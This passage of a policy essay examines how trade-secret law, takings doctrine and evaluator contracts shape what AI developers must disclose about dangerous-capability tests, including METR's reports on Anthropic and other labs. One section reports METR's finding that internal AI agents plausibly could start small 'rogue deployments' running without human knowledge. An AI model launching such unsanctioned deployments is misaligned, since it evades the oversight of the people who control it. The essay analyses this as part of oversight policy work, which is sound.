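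The public may get less access to AI files than to medicines files. The judgments allow an agency to examine documents individually but do not require it, and the Commission could ask the courts to accept a general presumption against disclosing AI files. It would have a good argument once it opened formal proceedings, because the rules then limit access to the full file to a few named outside advisers. The courts accepted presumptions in competition cases partly because public requests would have undermined similar limits. The argument is weaker for a model report that a developer sends routinely under the code of practice. OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their security incidents fall between these cases, and the exception for investigations may already protect them.

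Publication could also do more commercial harm to an AI developer than to a drug company. For eight years after a new medicine's approval, EU law generally prevents a rival from relying on the original company's trial data to get its own product approved. Nothing comparable stops an AI developer from using a testing method it has read about.

A requester could still claim an overriding public interest, but a general appeal to transparency would rarely be enough. For information that relates to emissions into the environment, a separate EU regulation deems the public interest to override commercial interests. In 2019 the General Court annulled refusals to release studies of the weedkiller glyphosate on that basis. The EU has no equivalent rule for information about dangerous AI capabilities.

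### What a promise of secrecy gains and costs

Officials may receive more information if they promise to keep it secret. The nuclear industry's reports in *Critical Mass* drew on candid accounts from plant staff, and the industry body could have stopped supplying the reports if the regulator had made them public. AI developers can also stop sharing information under the federal framework. The invented company might lend an agency its unreleased model and explain its failed fixes in private, but send only its published report if a reporter could obtain the rest.

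The argument is weaker when a company must submit its results. Drug companies cannot sell a medicine in the EU without submitting their studies, so they keep submitting them even though the public may read them later. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). But a developer required to submit results could still write less down.

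The harm from secrecy is clearest when the regulator has already made a mistake. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as safe before the crashes. When it cleared the plane to fly again, outside engineers could not see the technical evidence they needed to check its work, so the public had to trust the same agency again. An AI regulator that wrongly accepted the hypothetical company's biology test would be equally hard to correct, since nobody outside the company and the agency would know what the test involved.

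An agency can reduce this drawback by telling developers in advance that it will keep their methods, questions and exact compute secret but publish its own conclusion, the threshold it used and the main scores. A developer that took part on those terms would have no assurance that the scores would stay private, and Exemption 4 would protect them much less. Some developers might refuse to join a voluntary program on these terms. But the leading ones already publish many of their own scores, so they would have to accept little more than the government publishing its scores as well.

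## Constitutional limits on making trade secrets public

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the same rule binds the states. The Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property. If a law makes an AI developer publish a trade secret, the government may therefore owe the developer compensation, and in some cases a court may block the law.

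A constitutional claim is much weaker when only a regulator sees the secret, because rivals learn nothing if officials keep it confidential. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires large investment managers to report their holdings. One of them, Full Value Advisors, said its positions were trade secrets and asked for an exemption, but gave the SEC too little information to decide the request. According to Hedge Fund Law Report, the D.C. Circuit (2011) held that requiring disclosure to the agency violated neither the Fifth Amendment nor the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court dismissed the rest of the challenge as premature.

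### Monsanto's pesticide data

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the basic rules in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A company that wanted to sell a pesticide had to register it with EPA and submit test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data. EPA could consider that data when a competitor applied to register a similar product, so the competitor did not have to repeat the research. EPA could also release much of the data to the public. Monsanto sued over both practices.

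The Court first held that the data was property to the extent that Missouri law protected it as a trade secret. An owner can sell a trade secret or place it in a trust, much like other property. EPA argued that federal pesticide law overrode any state property right. The Court answered that if Congress could do that, the ban on uncompensated takings would lose all its force.

Whether EPA had taken the property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. The law had changed twice, so the Court considered three periods separately.

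| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided at the time | Would EPA's use or publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Pesticide law did not address disclosure of safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | EPA could not publish trade secrets, or use them for a competitor's application without consent | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
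| From October 1, 1978 | Competitors could rely on the data after a period of exclusive use, and EPA could publish most safety data at any time | No |

In the middle period, Monsanto could mark data as a trade secret, and if EPA agreed, the statute guaranteed confidentiality. That guarantee gave Monsanto a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and submitted its data anyway. The Court noted that the company could have kept a product's data private by selling the product only abroad.

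The ruling on the period before the 1972 pesticide law is harder to defend. The Trade Secrets Act already applied to federal officials, but the Court said it did not guarantee confidentiality. The Court reasoned that because the industry had long caused public concern, the government might well decide later that disclosure was in the public interest. Justice O'Connor disagreed, pointing out that the Act carried criminal penalties, while the 1972 law prescribed none for most disclosures. She thought companies had at least as much reason to expect secrecy before 1972 as after it.

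Even for the middle period, Monsanto could only claim compensation from the federal government, not stop EPA from using or publishing the data. The Court found "no constitutional infirmity" in the provisions and lifted the lower court's injunction, although Hattingh describes it as striking down part of the law.

Under the ruling, a regulator can cause a taking without publishing anything. For example, an AI agency might promise to use the invented company's 400 biology questions only to review that company's models, then use them to approve a rival's. The rival would avoid the cost of writing its own test, and the company that wrote the questions might have a takings claim.

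Second, the Court said in a footnote that a company cannot claim a taking for sales it loses because disclosure reveals its product's harmful side effects. Those losses come from customers valuing the product less, while a trade secret's value lies in its advantage over competitors. If a law made the invented company reveal that its safeguard fails one time in five, it would have no takings claim for the customers it lost. It might have a claim if it had to disclose its notes on failed fixes, because rivals could use them.

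### The Massachusetts tobacco law

In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish the information if doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and if its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies had tried to copy one another's brands by chemical analysis and failed. They argued that ranked ingredient lists would make copying much easier, and Massachusetts did not dispute that. They had never challenged a Texas law that required similar lists but kept trade secrets confidential.

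In the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), two of the three judges ruled for the companies, for different reasons. Judge Torruella applied the test from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about building an office tower above New York's Grand Central Terminal. Under that test, a court weighs three factors:

- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the government has interfered with reasonable investment-backed expectations;
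- the character of the government's action, including what the public gains from it.

Torruella found that the companies had some reasonable expectation of secrecy and that the potential loss was enormous, since brands such as Marlboro were worth billions of dollars. Those two factors might not have been enough, but the third decided the case, because Massachusetts could destroy the secrets entirely by showing only that publication "could" help. He thought that confidential filing, as in Texas, or public reporting of a few harmful ingredients, as in Minnesota, might serve public health just as well.

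Judge Selya thought that Torruella should have ended his analysis after considering the companies' expectations. Selya read *Monsanto* to mean that publishing a secret that its owner reasonably expected to keep is a taking, however good the government's reasons. Selya also favored extending the Supreme Court's rule in *Lucas* (1992) to trade secrets. Under that rule, a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is generally a taking, and the court does not weigh the public benefit. Extending *Lucas* was a secondary point in Selya's opinion, although Musser presents it as his reason for ruling against Massachusetts.

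Judge Lipez, dissenting, agreed that publishing a full ingredient list would almost certainly be a taking. But he reasoned that the state might publish only the harmful ingredients, and that the companies could sue before it published anything. He therefore saw no reason to strike down the whole law in advance.

The Ninth Circuit, which is hearing xAI's appeal over California's training-data law, has since taken a view closer to Lipez's. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), it rejected an industry challenge to an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report information about their prices and lets the state publish even trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The court found that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported the challenge, which was to the law as a whole. Oregon had not published any trade secrets, according to inversecondemnation, a blog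 on takings law, and a challenge to the publication of a particular secret could be much stronger.

### Applying the tests to an evaluation method

If a state required developers to publish their testing methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, the invented company would have to release the software, prompts and retry rules that raised its model's score from 48% to 71%. The ruling against xAI suggests that the company would first have to identify the parts that rivals lack.

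The rule for total loss would help the company if a court applied it. The company could keep using the method after publication, but the U.S. Supreme Court called such continued usefulness irrelevant in *Monsanto*, because the property's value lies in exclusive access. However, persuading a court to apply the rule would be difficult. In *Lucas*, the Court warned that regulation may make personal property, as opposed to land, worthless without compensation to the owner. Hattingh knew of no successful claim that a law had taken a trade secret automatically, without any weighing of interests.

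Under *Penn Central*, the economic impact would depend on how long the method stayed valuable. A cigarette recipe can earn money for decades, whereas rivals may develop a better testing method within a year. The company's expectations would depend on the law in force when the company built the method. The state would also have to explain why the public needed the code itself, when the company could describe its method in general terms and show the code to a regulator in confidence. Publishing the code would let other researchers check the score, which is a better reason than Massachusetts had for publishing whole recipes. But that reason would be much weaker if researchers could check the score under a duty of confidence.

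A duty to publish the complete method would therefore be at serious risk of being struck down, at least by a court that followed Torruella. A duty to publish both scores, the threshold and a general account of the testing would be much safer, because it would give rivals little they could use.

### Whether today's exemptions could block stricter laws

Hattingh argues that if developers come to rely on trade-secret exemptions like those in California, New York and Illinois, a court might find that the developers reasonably expected secrecy and hold that a later, stricter law takes their property. This is one reason Hattingh wants the laws to include a public-interest limit from the start.

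The tobacco case supports the argument because Massachusetts had never promised the companies confidentiality for these lists. Torruella inferred their expectation from the state's general protection of trade secrets and from other laws that had stopped short of publishing complete recipes. A court could treat three states' AI exemptions as the same kind of evidence. The Oregon case also supports the argument. Judge Bea, writing separately in the Ninth Circuit, thought drug companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception.

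*Monsanto* limits this argument, however. Congress gave pesticide companies an explicit guarantee in 1972 and withdrew it in 1978. The Court upheld the new terms for everything submitted afterwards, so the old guarantee protected only data submitted while it was in force. A permission to redact is also weaker than a guarantee, since it gives developers no assurance that the rule will stay the same.

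The constitutional risk is therefore greatest for laws that apply retroactively. California would take a large risk if it published the confidential summaries of internal use that developers have already sent it, because its law exempts those summaries from public-records requests. A law covering tests of future models would be easier to defend, although a developer could still object that it had built its method under the old rules, as the tobacco companies had developed their recipes before 1996. Two years' notice would weaken that objection, because AI develops so quickly that many methods built in reliance on the exemption would be obsolete before the duty to disclose began. Test questions might keep their value for longer.

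The Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo* (2001), a Rhode Island land dispute, that an owner who acquires property after a restriction takes effect can still challenge it. But courts give weight to whether the owner had notice of the restriction. In *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), the First Circuit found that a company had no reasonable expectation of secrecy if it signed the contract after a disclosure law took effect.

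### Disclosure as the price of selling a product

A legislature can try to avoid a taking by letting a developer sell its model in the state only if it publishes certain information. The developer can refuse and stay out of the market. In *Monsanto*, the Court accepted this kind of bargain, saying that giving up data in exchange for a registration "can hardly be called a taking" as long as the company knew the conditions and they were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

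The objection is that the government may not impose an "unconstitutional condition" by making people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit it controls, at least where the benefit has little to do with the property at stake. Both judges in the *Philip Morris* majority thought Massachusetts had done this. Torruella reasoned that Monsanto had received valuable benefits from the government, including a registration and a period of exclusive use, while the tobacco companies would receive only permission to go on selling a legal product.

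The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a requirement that raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government. It held that selling raisins was not a special government benefit, and said *Monsanto* was different because it concerned information on the hazards of pesticides.

A frontier model that can help someone make a biological weapon is more like a pesticide than like raisins, and information about that danger is closely related to the product's sale. But developers don't need a license to release a model in California, so a state that required them to disclose their methods would be giving them little in return. The exchange would look fairer if developers that published their methods got a real benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits. It would look less fair if the duty covered models already on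 the market. California's training-data law reaches back to 2022, and Hattingh notes that developers can't now undo a decision to enter the market then.

### Musser's four suggestions

In June 2026 Musser offered legislators four ways to reduce the risk, presenting them as risk management because the law is so uncertain.

The first is to rely less on public disclosure. A legislature could set a numerical standard for a model's performance, or make developers liable for harm, without requiring them to publish anything. But legislators often turn to disclosure because they cannot agree on a standard. Musser's example is fairness. Researchers have shown that when groups reoffend at different rates, an algorithm that predicts reoffending cannot satisfy several intuitive definitions of fairness at once. A standard for biological risk would also need a trusted test, and somebody outside the company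 would have to see the results.

Musser also suggests designing disclosure duties around *Monsanto*. Where a developer must submit information to get a license or another benefit, the law should not promise permanent secrecy and should explain when officials may publish the information. Some scholars think a developer has no takings claim without such a promise, but others consider the arrangement an unconstitutional condition. The arrangement may also discourage developers from sharing information voluntarily.

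The third suggestion is to let companies claim compensation outside the federal courts, such as through arbitration. Musser considers this perhaps the most important of the four, because a court has less reason to strike down a law that provides for payment. *Monsanto* is only a partial precedent. The pesticide law provided arbitration when EPA used a company's data for a competitor, who then paid for it. It provided no compensation for publication, so Monsanto would have had to sue the federal government for that. If an AI law required a valuable method to be published, the state would usually have to pay, and an arbitrator would have to set a price for something that no one had ever sold.

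The First Circuit's opinions do not quite support Musser's claim that the court struck down the tobacco law because the law provided no way to claim compensation. Torruella noted that courts do not normally block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation, but Massachusetts had failed to raise the point. Another state could argue from the beginning that money is the only remedy.

Finally, states should be ready to defend their laws in court. Governments sometimes owe no compensation for property they take in an emergency, and they have more freedom to regulate property when protecting public health. Musser thinks these principles arguably extend to safety testing of frontier models. But the tobacco law was also a public health measure, and it failed because the benefit of publication was too speculative. A state would have a stronger case if it could show that readers had misjudged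 a serious risk because a developer had withheld specific information.

### Compelled speech

A developer can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Compensation would not cure that violation. Courts uphold rules that require businesses to state plain facts about their products far more readily than rules that make them express opinions on controversial subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech.

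The same court upheld Oregon's drug-price law a year later. According to the industry group PhRMA (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, the judges applied intermediate scrutiny to reporting requirements about specific products. They accepted the state's interest in correcting an information imbalance between companies and the public. Judge Bea dissented on this point and would have applied the strictest test to the duty to disclose pricing strategy.

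An evaluation score of 71% is a fact about a product, so a duty to publish it should be fairly easy to defend under the Oregon ruling. A duty to explain why the company considers its remaining risks acceptable comes closer to requiring an opinion. A challenge to California's SB 53 might focus on the duty to explain, because redacting trade secrets would not remove the objection that the company is being made to give an opinion.

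### The European approach

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 and property, including intellectual property, in Article 17. Under Article 52, the EU may limit these rights by law if the limit respects their essence and is proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Article 17 also requires fair compensation for anyone deprived of their possessions. For a disclosure duty, the main question is usually whether the EU may impose it at all, whereas in the United States it is often whether the government must pay.

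The Court of Justice applied the proportionality test to secret recipes in *ABNA* (2005), before the Charter became binding. EU law required makers of animal feed to print the percentage of each ingredient on the label, within a margin of 15%, and to give customers the exact percentages on request. The Court upheld the labelling rule but struck down the duty to give exact percentages because it went further than protecting public health required. By the same reasoning, a duty to publish a range for the invented company's training compute would be easier to defend than a duty to publish the exact number.

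## What independent evaluators may see and publish

The constitutional limits on compelled disclosure do not apply when a developer agrees to let an evaluator see and publish its secrets, because nobody has taken its property. In 2026 the leading developers showed evaluators much more than before, but they usually kept the right to remove confidential details from what the evaluators published. In the most important case so far, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

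### What a contract decides

Suppose the invented company asks an outside evaluator to check its finding that its model falls below the biological threshold. Their contract will specify which models, documents and staff the evaluator can access, and for how long. It will also specify which of the evaluator's employees may read the material, how they must protect it, what the evaluator may publish, and what the company may remove before publication.

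The AI Office can demand the same material under a statute, set a deadline and fine a company that refuses. Outside experts appointed by the European Commission get access through the Commission's order. An evaluator working under contract can only ask for the material. If the company won't explain how it raised the score from 48% to 71%, the evaluator can give up the job or, if the contract allows it, report the refusal.

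An evaluator may publish anything the developer agrees to, whereas the law usually stops a regulator from releasing trade secrets, even when officials want the public to see them. An evaluator that published without the developer's agreement would break its contract, and the developer might also sue it for misappropriating a trade secret.

A developer also has to trust the evaluator to guard its secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

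### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice commits developers to giving evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. It mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels that they believe match those phrases.

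The levels of access depend partly on how much of the model an evaluator can see. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's intermediate reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. White-box access is complete, so evaluators can study the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it (train it further).

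| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

At AL1, an evaluator could run its own biology questions on the invented company's model. Correct solutions to dangerous laboratory problems would show that the model had the ability, and deeper access would add little. Failure would be less conclusive, because a filter might have blocked the answers or the prompts might have been poor. Even under black-box access, a developer can offer a version of the model that does not refuse requests and can switch off its filters. The model's written reasoning also helps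 testers tell a refusal from a real inability.

At AL2, the evaluator would know a good deal about how the company reached 71% and could try to get a higher score. It could then say whether the company had tested the model properly, which is more useful than a second score from a different test. At AL3, it could also fine-tune the model on biology and see whether the score crossed the threshold. If the score stayed below the threshold after a serious attempt, that would be the best available evidence that the model lacked the ability, though someone might still find a better method later.

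The length of access also limits what evaluators can learn. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator with a few days can run tests it has already written but has little chance to design new ones or find out why one failed.

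Deeper access puts more secrets at risk. Token probabilities alone can let an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design, and an evaluator who tests the safeguards closely learns how to get around them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and logs of which files an evaluator opened. They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. That argument is weak because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access, which is little evidence of whether they would gain from deeper access.

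The levels also cover only what an evaluator sees, not what it may publish. If an AL3 evaluator may publish nothing, its work can improve the developer's decisions, but the public learns nothing from it. An AL1 evaluator that is free to publish can at least give readers a modest result and the evidence for it.

### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days, saying assessors should have "editorial independence". On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies had wanted strict control until at least October 5, the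 two said, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

The companies were mainly worried about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices and could take proprietary information to a rival. The worry is reasonable, because an evaluator who spends weeks among researchers may learn which approaches failed and what the company plans to try next, and would still know this after moving to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues mention a similar risk, that evaluators with several clients might pass on know-how unintentionally. The developers also have a lot of money at stake. Reuters notes that they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings.

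Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports while they learned how its models work. Some review is reasonable, because a new evaluator can easily misread a result, and the developer's staff may be the only people who would notice. But a right to correct mistakes would be enough for that, and a right to approve the whole report also lets the developer block one that is accurate but unwelcome.

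OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic said publicly that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic aimed to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

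These terms are compatible with a narrow reading of Amodei's promise, under which an evaluator can publish a key finding in full while the developer removes the evidence for it. Another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the two sides can end up arguing over redactions, because some of what developers most want to protect is also evidence of how risky a model is. For the invented company, this would include its testing method, which a rival would want to copy and an evaluator would need to describe.

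To prevent leaks, the negotiators also discussed having a developer's employees watch embedded teams as they work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers would make theft harder, but the developer's researchers may speak less freely with a colleague listening. The restriction on working at two developers would have fairly minor drawbacks if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organizations, one evaluator could no longer compare several developers at once, and few others have the skill to take over some of the work.

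### METR's report on four developers

METR made that kind of comparison in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May. It studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March 2026, and asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop.

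METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval, so the new terms gave it more independence.

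METR acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could have withdrawn silently until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left besides the four that stayed. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some interesting supporting details without saying so. It also sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

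METR said it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the project and its smaller decisions. An evaluator that insists on publishing an embarrassing detail may not be given access again the next year. A regulator with a statutory power to demand information has less reason to worry about losing access.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

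METR then got much deeper access to a single company. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and saw forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

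METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public evidence comes mostly from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks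 than its rivals' are.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Its reasons were redacted, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further.

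Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR used that right at the top of the report and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information.

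METR's terms have varied between projects, even with the same developer. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an agreement that let Anthropic edit the text.

| METR's project | What METR saw | What the developer could change | What METR told readers about the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies' internal models and non-public information | Non-public information about itself | Cuts that METR considered highly relevant |
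| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and API access for 10 business days | The wording, with METR signing off on the final text | That Anthropic could review and edit the text |
| Research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and which conclusions depended on them |

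A statement of what was redacted helps readers decide how much to trust a report. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the cuts in an online comment. They included details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and Sato said none had affected METR's conclusions. A reader could reasonably ignore those cuts, but not the ones made in November.

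Such statements do not cover evidence that a developer never put in its report, and neither does California's redaction rule. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, says that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence that it only summarized, such as a staff survey, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate. The summary contained an error because Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR caught the mistake, but someone who read only the summary could hardly have done so.

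### Two versions of the August risk report

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was more confident than the private version that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

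Anthropic's caution about its estimate makes the public wording easier to defend, but "not yet by a factor of 2" is equally true of 1.2 and 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of 2. As Cotra summarizes the version in force since July, Anthropic reaches a threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Readers of the public report could have thought the company was well short of that threshold, when the private report showed it might already have reached it.

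The public version made an early warning harder to notice, but it did not hide an immediate danger, since METR also considered the catastrophic risk low.

In a sentence it left out of the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that the speedup might exceed two. That sentence would make a fairly poor trade secret. A rival that read it would learn that Anthropic's research might be moving twice as fast, and could decide to invest more in automating its own research, but would not learn how Anthropic had achieved the speedup. The sentence is now public. Anthropic could have redacted it from METR's review but apparently chose not to, so perhaps it never needed to be secret.

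### Whether a regulator has seen the evidence

Nobody has said publicly whether any regulator has received the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment, or the private version of the August report. Several authorities could ask for either.

The AI Office could try to request the information under its legal powers. Anthropic might answer that the evidence concerns internal research, and it is unsettled how far the AI Act applies before a model goes on the market. METR gives the AI Office technical assistance, but its contract with a developer would presumably forbid it from passing on the developer's secrets. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both Anthropic and METR. If it has demanded the material, the public may not find out, because the FTC keeps such documents confidential. California receives developers' own summaries of the risks from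 internal use.

Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra. The filing did not give them the evidence for that conclusion. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

If no authority has the evidence, METR's small team may be the only outsiders who have studied it closely, and METR has no power to make Anthropic act on what it found. The contract would also normally prevent METR from giving a regulator the redacted pages as a warning, unless the regulator demanded them or a whistleblower law applied.

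### Staff who talk to evaluators

Interviews tell evaluators a lot, so a developer can also limit what evaluators find by controlling who speaks to them and how. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

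The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and responded that talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, all three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

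Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. A company must be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, and permission to talk to METR need not cover every document. But even if OpenAI was right, the remaining staff may now be unsure what they can safely tell an evaluator, and the cautious ones will probably say less.

Federal and Californian whistleblower protections mainly cover reports to officials, so they give little help to a researcher who tells METR, a private nonprofit, about a dangerous result. A contract between the developer and the evaluator could offer more protection by listing the subjects that staff may discuss and stating that the developer will not punish anyone for answering questions about those subjects in good faith.

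### What a reader can conclude from a verdict without its evidence

Readers have to take some claims in METR's November report on trust more than others. They can partly check the claim that progress has sped up. The public chart includes internal models as well as released ones, and Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule out the view that little has changed apart from one jump. All the estimates METR reported for the index are above 1, which suggests acceleration. The amount is less clear, because an index of 1.1 would mean much less acceleration than one of 2.9.

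Readers can check much less of METR's claims that AI caused most of the acceleration and that METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration, because METR's reasons are missing. Readers mainly have to take METR's word for both claims, and the value of that word depends on METR's competence and independence.

There are good reasons to take METR's verdict seriously. METR took no money from Anthropic, and in May it had publicly found one of the company's arguments inadequate. According to Mowshowitz, its team had also not expected much acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. But the verdict is a weak test of METR's independence because it agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who had been saying since September that AI was increasingly building its own successors.

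The redacted evidence is not necessarily more alarming than the rest. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish, and he may be right. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another competent team might have read the same files and settled on 1.5. A developer could address this without publishing anything more by giving a second evaluator the same access and letting it report separately. If the two disagreed, readers would at least know how much the conclusion depended on judgment.

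Readers can still use the headline figure. Cotra used it to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumed that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. In that simple model, output rises with the square root of labor, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labor. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times, close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

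Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and the squaring is one reason. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the result would be far smaller. Anthropic redacted the files containing the evidence that might settle the matter.

Withholding evidence also does more harm in a young field. Investors can rely on a financial auditor's short opinion without seeing the company's books because they know which accounting rules the auditor applied. AI safety has few such rules. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before METR's assessment came out, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Standards would have to come from researchers criticizing one another's methods, and they can't properly criticize the methods behind a report that leaves out most of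 its best evidence.

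## Verifying results without revealing the secrets behind them

When Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, readers had to rely on METR's judgment. Cryptography and specialized hardware can replace some of that trust by letting a developer prove particular facts about a test while keeping the model's weights, the test questions or both hidden. But each method proves only a narrow fact, which is often not the one a regulator most needs to know.

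### Committing to a log

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer publicly fix the contents of a file without showing the file to anyone. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

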